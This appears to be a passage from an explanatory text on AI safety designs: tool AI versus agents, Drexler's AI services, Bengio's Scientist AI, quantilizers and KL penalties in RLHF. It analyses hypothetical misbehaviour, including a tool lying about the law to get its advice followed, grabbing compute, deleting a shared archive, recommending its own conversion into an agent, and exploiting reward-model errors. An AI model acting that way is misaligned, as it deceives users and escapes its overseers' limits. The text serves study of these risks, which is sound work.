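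Several features of the program keep its effects small. It has no code for carrying out actions. It has no aim that outlasts the query, because it builds the utility function from one request and uses it only to score imagined futures. It never scores its own report, so a misleading report has no advantage over an honest one. Its data and list of actions are fixed, so the calculation ends, and it has no step for getting more data or computing power.

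Karnofsky put the contrast more simply in a 2012 essay, part of which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A tool and an agent can both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while the agent executes the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can build either one, and Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily display its best candidate answers with their scores.

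Karnofsky also distinguished his proposal from an *oracle*, an AI that answers questions. The discussions he had seen usually treated an oracle as an agent locked in a box, with its own utility function. Such an oracle might have reasons to influence the world through its answers. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists some examples from Bostrom: the oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or get them to change the world so that questions about it became easier. An oracle that earned a point for each correct forecast of the lunch queue could advise the head teacher to give every pupil the same sandwich at a fixed minute. Karnofsky's program earns no points, so it has no such reason to influence what people do.

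### A loop that carries out the advice

Tallinn's main objection was that anyone could undo these limits with a few more lines of code. He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks the predictor which data to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. In general, such a loop has four steps:

1. Ask the predictor which action would best serve the goal.
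2. Carry out the action.
3. Add the results to the data.
4. Go back to step 1.

If the head teacher's program ran in this loop, it would close the canteen. If parents then called a meeting to reopen it, the next query would include the meeting in its data, and the best-scoring action might be to cancel the hall booking. The loop executes actions, keeps the goal from one query to the next and brings in new data, so it supplies everything the reporting program lacked. Because the prediction function is the same in both cases, inspecting it alone can't show how far its effects will reach.

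Karnofsky accepted that such a loop was probably easy to add, but he doubted that people would add it, at least before they were very confident that it was safe. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless someone connects it. He thought connecting the two was neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that most software already acts without asking, but people notice the programs that make suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. He added that AI programmers were generally more interested in building self-driving cars than programs that give directions. His examples show that people let software act when asking them first would take too long or add too little. They are weaker evidence about a general planner,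 because software such as a fuel controller can do little outside its one task.

### Could the calculation itself do harm?

Even without a loop, Tallinn doubted that the calculation would be harmless. On the phone he had worried about a system that turned the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check an answer, much like Bostrom's AI with the Riemann hypothesis. In the emails he proposed that anyone who thinks they have designed a safe oracle should test the claim by considering an extremely hard question, such as whether P equals NP (the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check). He wrote that the system obviously prefers a future in which the question has an answer, has powerful parts that work towards one, and may know physics better than its designers do. He asked what mechanism guarantees that the computation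 has no harmful side effects.

Karnofsky replied only that this sounded like a reasonable question for someone worried about an oracle, but his other emails imply an answer. His program runs a calculation and has no preference about whether the question gets answered. If people can consider an action without performing it, a computer can too.

This is a good answer for a program with a fixed machine and a time limit. Suppose one program has an hour on a single computer, while another can rent servers on the company's account whenever its search is going slowly. More computing power would help both with P versus NP, but only the second can get more. If it chooses steps by how likely they are to produce an answer, it may keep renting servers until the account is empty, even if it has no goals concerning the world beyond those servers.

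Tallinn also suspected that the pseudo-code hid all the difficult problems inside the prediction function, and Yudkowsky thought it hid even more. For example, the program tries every action on its list, which no real planner could do. A plan with 20 steps and ten choices at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. A real planner has to choose which plans to examine, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants.

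Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to outdo humanity would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Karnofsky had imagined copying the human method of prediction and running it on better hardware. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by studying the problem and inventing a new program for it, not by using the planning method in their heads.

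If he is right, the inside of a powerful tool would look little like the simple loop over a fixed list. A program that writes and runs other programs is much harder to check. Yudkowsky also argued, in an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes, that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. This may be true, but those goals could be entirely about the calculation, such as trying the most promising branch first. A chess program has goals of that kind and doesn't interfere with anything outside the board. The risk arises when the search can choose steps that change the outside world, as it can in the program that rents servers.

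### Choosing what to tell the user

Yudkowsky argued that displaying the answer isn't trivial either. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, the full reason was a tree of billions of positions. A future AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. After taking enough such answers on trust, the designers would want the program to favour plans that people can understand. The program would then have to predict how its explanation would affect the person reading it.

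Yudkowsky gives a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts that he will end his life if told he will certainly die soon, which would get rid of the disease at no cost, so it gives him that answer.

In this example, the program scores its report by what the report will cause. Karnofsky's program scores a plan by what would happen if someone carried it out. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes much of this difference, and argues that a system can optimise its advice without optimising it to win acceptance. The head teacher's program could choose among three reports like this:

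| Report | Minutes saved if she follows it | Chance that she follows it | Average minutes saved by displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagger the classes, with an honest account of the disruption | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Open a second till, with an honest account of the cost | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| Open a second till, with a false claim that the law requires it | 6 | 95% | 5.7 |

If the program ranks reports by how many minutes would be saved if she followed them, it recommends staggering the classes, because the lie would not raise a report's rank. But it tells the lie if it ranks reports by the average effect of displaying them.

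A developer could accidentally switch from one ranking to the other. If a company trained its adviser on records of which suggestions customers followed and what resulted, the training would reward persuasive reports as well as good plans, even though the finished system still only displayed text. Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

### The user as the means

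A tool can have enormous effects while working exactly as intended, because its user may carry out a far-reaching plan. Karnofsky granted this from the start, calling his imagined system an "enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, including weapons powerful enough to take over the world. If several groups had such systems, he thought the first reckless and unethical person to switch one on would probably win.

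Karnofsky concluded from this that the danger came from greedy or malicious users, and that research on giving AI good goals would not stop them. He thought the system would be safe with a well-meaning user who let other people check what he did. Tallinn replied that a well-meaning user could also cause a disaster, through a bug or an ambiguous question. The canteen example supports both views. The head teacher caught the mistake because the plan was short and its main effect was obvious, but she might have missed a similar mistake on page 900 of a plan for the national electricity grid.

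Gwern adds that people check a tool's answers less the more they trust it, and cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people. A user who approves everything is in effect a slow version of Tallinn's loop. The number of users also matters. An app that gives each driver the quickest route has no aim to change the traffic, but it can send thousands of drivers down the same residential street and make everyone's journey longer. Gwern notes that people in Los Angeles regularly accuse route planners of this.

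### The plan to build an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argued that a tool might even recommend its own conversion into an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and possibly able to improve itself. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the tool, the better this plan is. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated project that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

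An instruction to suggest a plan and then stop ends the program's own calculation, but it doesn't limit the plan's effects. This was the reply to a commenter who objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop wouldn't create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. The same reply applies to the head teacher's program. Its list could include "Install software that manages the canteen permanently", and that plan could well have the best score.

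But the title is an overstatement. A tool that ranks this plan first doesn't want anything, just as a route planner doesn't when it recommends the motorway. Armstrong also suggests that a tool might hide this part of the plan, depending on its preferences. To do that, it would have to choose what to report based on the report's effects, as the program that lied about the law did. If the report is honest, the user can reject the plan. The remaining argument is a prediction that advice to turn tools into agents will often be good by the user's own standards, and that people will often follow it. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop this from happening gradually, when each small step seems like a good idea at the time.

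Karnofsky's own proposals include small steps like this. Some critics objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. He added that once experience had shown particular kinds of data collection to be safe, developers could let the system do them without human review. This is sensible engineering, but it also moves the system from tool toward agent.

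### Why agents may outperform tools

Gwern gives two reasons why people would take that path. The first is speed. Suppose a decision takes ten seconds, five for the software and five for a person who checks its work. As long as the person stays, faster software can at most double the speed of the whole process. Once the software needs only a hundredth of a second, removing the person makes the process about 500 times faster. In a business like high-frequency trading, a firm that kept the person would be too slow to compete.

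The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

Gwern's second reason is that agents should be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem will learn more from the same resources than one that processes whatever it receives. He also offers what he calls a trivial proof, which is that an agent can always choose only to answer questions, so it can match any tool and do better whenever acting helps.

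The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it compares only performance. A burglar alarm that can also fire a shotgun can do everything an ordinary alarm does, but few people would want the added danger. Gwern also uses "agent" very broadly. His examples include attention mechanisms, which let a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input, such as one corner of a photograph. That is a choice within a calculation and involves no plan to change the world. His argument shows that intelligent systems need to make many such choices, but it gives much less reason to think they need to pursue outcomes outside the computer. Choosing which real experiments to run comes closer to pursuing such outcomes.

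His argument about speed is stronger. He accepts that laws and the fear of rare but severe failures may slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in some fields, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### AI as a set of services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* makes the most detailed case that society could have very powerful AI without building general agents. He proposes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a certain kind of task. Each service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover nearly anything people want done.

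Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces another and then stops. It could have superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, and use all of it to find the right word. Its developers would judge it by the quality of the translation and the resources used to produce it, not by what happens in the world afterwards. If they optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would spend its computing power only on the text, because acquiring resources or protecting itself would slow it down. In Drexler's view, strong optimisation for a bounded task therefore makes a system's behaviour narrower, the opposite of its effect on the broom with the cauldron.

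Drexler also separates developing a system from using it. In his model, one set of systems does the research, with plenty of data and computing power, and produces stable products that people test for a specific purpose before releasing them. The technology can improve very fast without any single system rewriting itself, which is how people usually imagine an AI becoming dangerous. He accepts that competition in markets and on battlefields will push people to hand over tactical decisions, where reaction time matters. He sees little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice.

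Gwern's argument about speed is the obvious challenge to this. What counts as tactics rather than strategy may also change if a company that responds to its rivals within the hour does better than one whose board meets monthly.

A system built from bounded services can still be unbounded. Suppose a company uses one service to find customers, another to write contracts and a third to make payments, and each finishes within a minute. If a simple scheduler starts the next service whenever one finishes, always choosing whatever is most likely to raise profits, the company has an agent that can run for decades. Drexler is right that a system of services need not behave like a single maximiser, but people could connect the services so that it did. He says that human organisations using AI services would naturally pursue goals such as acquiring resources. He also lists the creation of dangerous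 agents and help for malicious users among the risks of his model, and calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

As of 2026, his account fits only some of the evidence. Developers train a model with enormous resources and then release a fixed version, as he described. But the same general model can translate a letter, write a program and plan a holiday, so the limits on a task often come much more from the user's instructions and the surrounding software than from specialised training.

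### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of tool, called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about.

They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They think an AI needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing one would eliminate most of that risk. Their design is meant to remove goal-directedness altogether and also restrict the ability to act, in case one safeguard fails.

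Scientist AI has two parts. A *world model* generates theories about what caused the observed data and gives each theory a probability. An *inference machine* then takes a question and a proposed answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory) × P(answer if the theory is true)

Suppose fish are dying in a lake. Given the data, there is a 70% chance that fertiliser is killing them and a 30% chance that a parasite is. If the nearby farms stopped using fertiliser, the fish would have a 90% chance of recovering under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. The inference machine should therefore calculate the probability of recovery as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A system that used only the more likely theory would give 0.9, which is too confident.

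The safety argument is that 0.66 is the only correct output, so the system has no freedom to output 0.8 on the grounds that a higher number might persuade the farmers. Whether it learns to behave this way depends on how its developers score its predictions. One common rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Under this rule, if the true chance is 0.66, the forecaster gets its best average score by reporting 0.66. If the developers count recoveries double, the best-scoring forecast rises to about 0.8. Bengio and colleagues regard a system trained under the unweighted rule as having no goal, and one trained with the extra weight as having a preference.

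Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer, because its outputs would get closer to the correct probabilities, whereas they expect more computing power to make agents more dangerous. The guarantee holds only as computing power approaches infinity. A real neural network gives approximate answers and may never find the best theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter.

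Some questions have no single correct answer because the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose that if the system forecasts a bread shortage, people rush to the shops and a shortage follows 95% of the time. If it forecasts plenty, or nobody hears the forecast, a shortage follows 5% of the time. Forecasts of 95% and 5% are then both accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system should give. Bengio and colleagues would have the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect, which leaves 5% as the only answer. But in other cases, an answer chosen this way would be wrong about the real world as soon as people acted on it.

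They hope Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above a set threshold. If the threshold were 1% and the estimate ranged from 0.2% to 1.5%, a cautious guardrail would block the action. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent might find a way around it.

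Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Tallinn's loop also works on Scientist AI. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and feed the result back in. The researchers propose having another copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, but stress that no technical measure would be enough without laws and international agreements.

Gwern's claim that agents learn faster also applies here, since Scientist AI doesn't run experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply that its probabilities could be used to design good experiments, making it unnecessary to train an agent for scientific discovery. Other researchers are working on systems that do run experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems called AI Scientists, which are different from Scientist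 AI despite the similar name. They work with automated laboratories to generate hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and repeat the cycle. ARIA thinks they could greatly speed up discovery, but says that only early signs are visible so far.

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit launched in Montreal in June 2025 that is trying to build Scientist AI. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. The donation is progress, but the case for Scientist AI still rests mostly on theory, and its main competitors are agents that companies already sell.

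### From answering questions to acting

In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Early chatbots made this look like a good forecast, because they answered a question and then did nothing until the next one. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from 2023, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing them but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate in the end, because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

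Another commenter returned to Soares's cauldron, expecting that a robot controlled by a language model would soon have enough common sense to fill it without flooding the room, and would stop if asked. If giving a capable system an ordinary goal were as hard as Soares had suggested, GPT-4 should already have been failing in obvious ways by taking instructions too literally, but it mostly wasn't. This is fair evidence that an agent can understand the implied limits of a task. As the commenter acknowledged, it doesn't settle whether more capable agents would seek power or deceive people.

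The shift to agents has since gone much further. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) cites an essay in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic claim that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges into its products. This is one AI company's figure about its own work, and other businesses may be far behind. It also doesn't show how much autonomy Claude has, because the code would count the same whether a programmer approved every change or set a task in the morning and looked at the result in the evening.

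Karnofsky's technical claim has held up better than his prediction about people. Calculation can be separated from execution, since the same language model can suggest a command in a chat window or run inside a program that executes it. But this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, as Tallinn said. Karnofsky expected people to wait until they were very confident an agent was safe before connecting calculation to execution, but many reasonable people found it tempting and didn't wait.

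In Tallinn's version, the goal exists only in the loop, so stopping the loop also ends the pursuit of the goal. Today's agents differ because the model itself may have goals. Bengio and colleagues regard a language model trained only to predict human text as having no goals, but they think it becomes goal-directed when developers train it further to follow instructions and earn good ratings, as they usually do. Any preferences a model picks up from that training remain when someone removes the loop and uses the model only to answer questions.

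## Limiting how hard the system optimises

An agent with a harmless-looking goal becomes dangerous when it searches a huge range of plans for the single best one. Designers could leave the goal as it is and weaken the search, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls *mild optimisation*. The entry *Soft optimizer* in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a system asked to paint one car pink. It paints the car and stops, even though painting more cars would improve its score in the twentieth decimal place, because it isn't optimising that hard. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists mild optimisation among the open problems in building an AI that carries out limited orders. Such an AI may be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals by itself.

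### Choosing among good-enough plans

An instruction to stop at "good enough" is incomplete because it leaves open which good-enough plan the system should take. The satisficer with the cauldron might pour in a few buckets or divert the river, depending on which plan it found first.

Other simple rules for choosing among acceptable plans are no better. If the system takes the best one, it is a maximiser again. If it picks one at random, the result depends on how the designer counts plans. In the pink car example, there may be a million ways to seize a paint factory for every way to buy a tin of paint, so the system would probably seize a factory.

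The rule also has to cover whatever the system builds. A satisficer may be willing to turn itself into a maximiser, as Armstrong argued, and *Soft optimizer* points out that much smaller steps raise the same problem. Even a thermostat is a tiny optimiser, because it keeps pushing a room towards one temperature. A system that installs devices or writes programs is therefore constantly adding optimisation to the world. Designers want a rule that is *reflectively stable*, meaning that a system following it would not choose to replace it or to build something that ignores it. Satisficing isn't reflectively stable, because a satisficer accepts other ways of choosing as readily as its own.

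### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that picks plans at random but favours ordinary ones. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her paper on it, which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A *q-quantilizer*, where q is a fraction between 0 and 1, works like this:

1. The designer chooses a *base distribution*, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person doing the job would be to take it.
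2. The system ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and discards the rest.
4. It draws one of the remaining actions at random, with the same relative odds as in the base distribution.

If q is 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions with some probability in the base distribution. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the version in Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

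Suppose a system has to free up space on a company's servers, and the base distribution describes what human administrators do. One time in a million, an administrator deletes the shared archive, which frees the most space but is a catastrophe for the company.

| Action | Space freed | Administrators | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 10 GB | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
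| Compress old logs | 25 GB | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move videos to another disk | 60 GB | 15% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Remove duplicate backups | 90 GB | 4.9999% | 49.999% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Delete the shared archive | 400 GB | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |

The administrators free 26 GB on average, while the two quantilizers free about 75 GB and 90 GB. The maximiser frees 400 GB and always deletes the archive. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer deletes it once in 10,000 decisions, even though that action has the highest utility.

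### Where the guarantee comes from

Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base probability and scales it up to a total of 1, which means dividing by q. A discarded action gets 0, and an action at the cut-off keeps only part of its share. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

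Now let c(a) be the cost of the action, meaning any harm that the utility function leaves out. The cost can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q

The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, because the inequality holds for every possible cost. If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the chance of a catastrophe. When q is 0.01, a one-in-a-million chance under D becomes at most one in 10,000. If the chance under D never exceeds one in a million per decision, whatever happened earlier, the total chance over 1,000 decisions is at most 10%, compared with about 0.1% if the administrators made the decisions themselves.

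No other method that offers this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, a harm caused by that action alone would break the guarantee. A method that keeps the guarantee therefore achieves the most expected utility by making the top-ranked actions 1/q times as likely and discarding the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

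Quantilizing also helps with the problem of a satisficer becoming a maximiser. If administrators almost never respond to a full server by building a powerful optimiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. But this protection lasts only while such actions are unusual. Many programmers now hand their work to AI agents, so a base distribution that describes current practice would include plenty of delegation.

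### What the base distribution has to provide

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human work are the natural source, but they provide little evidence about very rare events. If 10,000 records contain no catastrophe, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to 3%.

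A quantilizer's guarantee is weaker for hard tasks. Suppose only one in a billion ordinary attempts to design a certain vaccine would work. To succeed reliably, the system needs a q of about a billionth, but with q that small, the guarantee allows a disaster that occurs in one in a million ordinary attempts to become certain. A quantilizer is useful only where ordinary attempts produce good plans much more often than disastrous ones.

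A small q also makes the system harder to build. When q is 0.01, a developer can get something similar by drawing 100 plans from the base distribution and taking the one with the best score, since this makes no plan more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. A q of one in a billion would require a billion draws, which is rarely practical. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

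The guarantee also covers only harm, so it doesn't protect the unrecorded good that ordinary actions do. Suppose a charity scores its grants by how many people they reach. Ninety-nine grants in a hundred do £1,000 of unrecorded good, and the other does £99,000 of unrecorded harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful grants reach the most people, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes only harmful grants. Expected harm rises by a factor of 100, as the guarantee allows, and the good that balanced it is lost. Carey (2019) proved in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that a quantilizer can guarantee its overall performance if this unrecorded good has an upper limit, but not otherwise.

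Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated games where the reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line but was rewarded for moving right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximise the reward exploited these flaws in all three games. The robot, for instance, leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring fraction of human games, came closer than the maximisers to doing what the designer wanted.

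However, imitating all the human games often worked just as well. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so it doesn't explain the method's success with the hopping robot. These quantilizers were also approximations that learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded games and might copy them badly.

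### Harmless steps that combine

Suppose a reservoir has ten gates, and engineers open each one on one day in ten, independently of the others. A single open gate does no harm, but opening all ten floods the town downstream. By chance, that would happen on one day in ten billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then takes over, with the goal of lowering the water level, and decides about each gate separately. For each gate, the top tenth of the engineers' ordinary decisions are the decisions to open it, so the quantilizer opens all ten. Making each gate ten times as likely to be open has made the flood ten billion times as likely.

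If the system ranked complete plans for all ten gates instead, the chance of a flood would be at most one in a billion. But ranking whole plans gives up much of the benefit. A manager who makes 1,000 slightly better decisions can transform a project, whereas a system limited to the best 1% of whole projects can do no better than a very good ordinary project. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to multi-step decisions and gives an efficient way to compute what the system should do. However, it assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps, and the flood is caused by the steps in combination.

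*Soft optimizer* raises the related worry that a system which avoids unlikely outcomes will also avoid lasting good outcomes, if those are very unlikely as things stand.

### Aiming for a range

A quantilizer still ranks actions by a utility function. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, which introduces a project by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, expresses doubt that any such function could adequately make a powerful AI behave morally. The project explores agents that have no utility function. The user instead gives the agent an *aspiration*, a target range for one or more measurable results.

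In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent chooses its actions so that the expected total of each measure stays within the target. Suppose Mickey wants about ten litres in the cauldron by evening. If rain adds four litres in the morning, the broom aims for six more; otherwise it aims for ten. At every step, the agent takes only actions that leave its target achievable. Many plans usually meet the target, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them.

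The main difference from a satisficer is the upper end of the range. If the aspiration is a 95% to 99% chance of a full cauldron, a plan that gives 99.9999% falls outside it, so the broom has no reason to keep adding precautions. But the broom could still meet a target of ten litres by diverting a river and letting in exactly that much. Because the target applies to an average, it could also toss a coin to choose between leaving the cauldron empty and adding twenty litres. The safety criteria have to exclude both plans.

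The criteria are very important, and an agent that optimises them too hard could exploit their flaws. *Soft optimizer* makes this point about systems that minimise their side effects, and recommends combining a limited goal, a penalty on impact and a mild search, so that none of them has to be perfect. Relying on explicit criteria gives a designer more control than relying on chance, but requires knowing more about what could go wrong.

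### Keeping a model close to its original

Companies that train language models already use something like mild optimisation. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers start with a *reference model* that has learned to predict text. They train a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to earn more reward. To keep it from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, they subtract a penalty for departing from the reference model:

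average reward − β × KL

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved:

KL = sum over all answers of P(answer) × ln[P(answer)/R(answer)]

P is the trained model's probability and R is the reference model's. If the reference model answers "yes" half the time and the trained model does so 90% of the time, the KL is 0.37 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the two models' probabilities are identical, the KL is zero.

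*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal result of this training is a model that multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A quantilizer has a fixed limit on this multiplier, but the trained model does not. If β is 1 and a one-in-a-million answer earns 20 more reward than all the others, the trained model gives that answer more than 99% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would give it at most once in 10,000.

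A strict limit on KL doesn't solve this, because KL is an average. Making a one-in-a-million answer appear 1% of the time requires a KL of only about 0.08 nats.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this gap becomes serious. It treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for large losses on the stock market. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, for example, errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A model that produces them once in 10,000 answers adds at least 100 to its average reward, at a KL of only 0.003 nats. If it instead produces errors above a billion once in ten million answers, the gain is the same and the KL is about 0.000005 nats.

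When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying almost identical to the reference model, and its typical answer is no better than before. If the chance of a large error instead falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the same strategy with errors of a million requires a divergence of about 100 nats from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty on this divergence improves the answers without limit.

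They then examined two reward models. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one plot was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text that one of the reward models overrated, but found none that a model could exploit to gain much reward. Outputting the best of these strings 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats.

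This is reassuring about those two models, but the proof of safety assumes that the errors are independent of quality, and they probably aren't. In earlier experiments, Leo Gao and colleagues found that too much optimisation still made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked. A developer could rule out enormous errors by capping the reward, but a trading system would then get the same reward for a bad day as for bankruptcy.

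### When the reference is only an imitation

Even with a perfect reward model, the reference model might not be trustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that the reference model only imitates people. In situations its training data doesn't cover, it can't predict exactly what people would do, so it has to give some probability to things they would never do, and a system trained for reward can seek those things out.

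In the theoretical model, the imitator considers every computer program that could explain the behaviour it has seen, and each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. One such program behaves like a person until some new kind of event occurs, then does whatever earns the most reward. If specifying this change takes 20 extra bits, the program keeps about a millionth of the weight of one that always behaves like a person, because both fit all the past data. When the event happens, the trained system can switch to maximising reward, which adds only about 14 nats of KL divergence in total, however long it continues.

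More data helps very little. It rules out twists that depend on events the imitator has already seen, but simple new events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They had it play a student, and trained a second copy to play a teacher who earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher's total KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the reward model scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came at the start, because the original model also predicted silence once both had been silent for a while.

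Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the untrained teacher's transcripts above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common, which suggests that developers should limit the total KL rather than the average per token. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the theorem's argument requires silence to be simple because it earns the most reward, and it was simple for a different reason.

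The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of human behaviour that is still plausible. If three explanations put the chance of some action at 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the leftover is the probability that the system asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the person. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic system, and an agent that must never do what a person might not do will miss some of the best superhuman plans.

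Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weakening optimisation in general would probably lose too much performance for the safety gained, because it restricts planning even where planning is harmless. A more promising approach, according to the paper, is to limit how far ahead training rewards a system for planning, as MONA does. How much performance matters depends on the task. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 would be adequate for clearing disks, but it would be of little use to a company that wants a drug no ordinary chemist would find.

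## Penalising side effects

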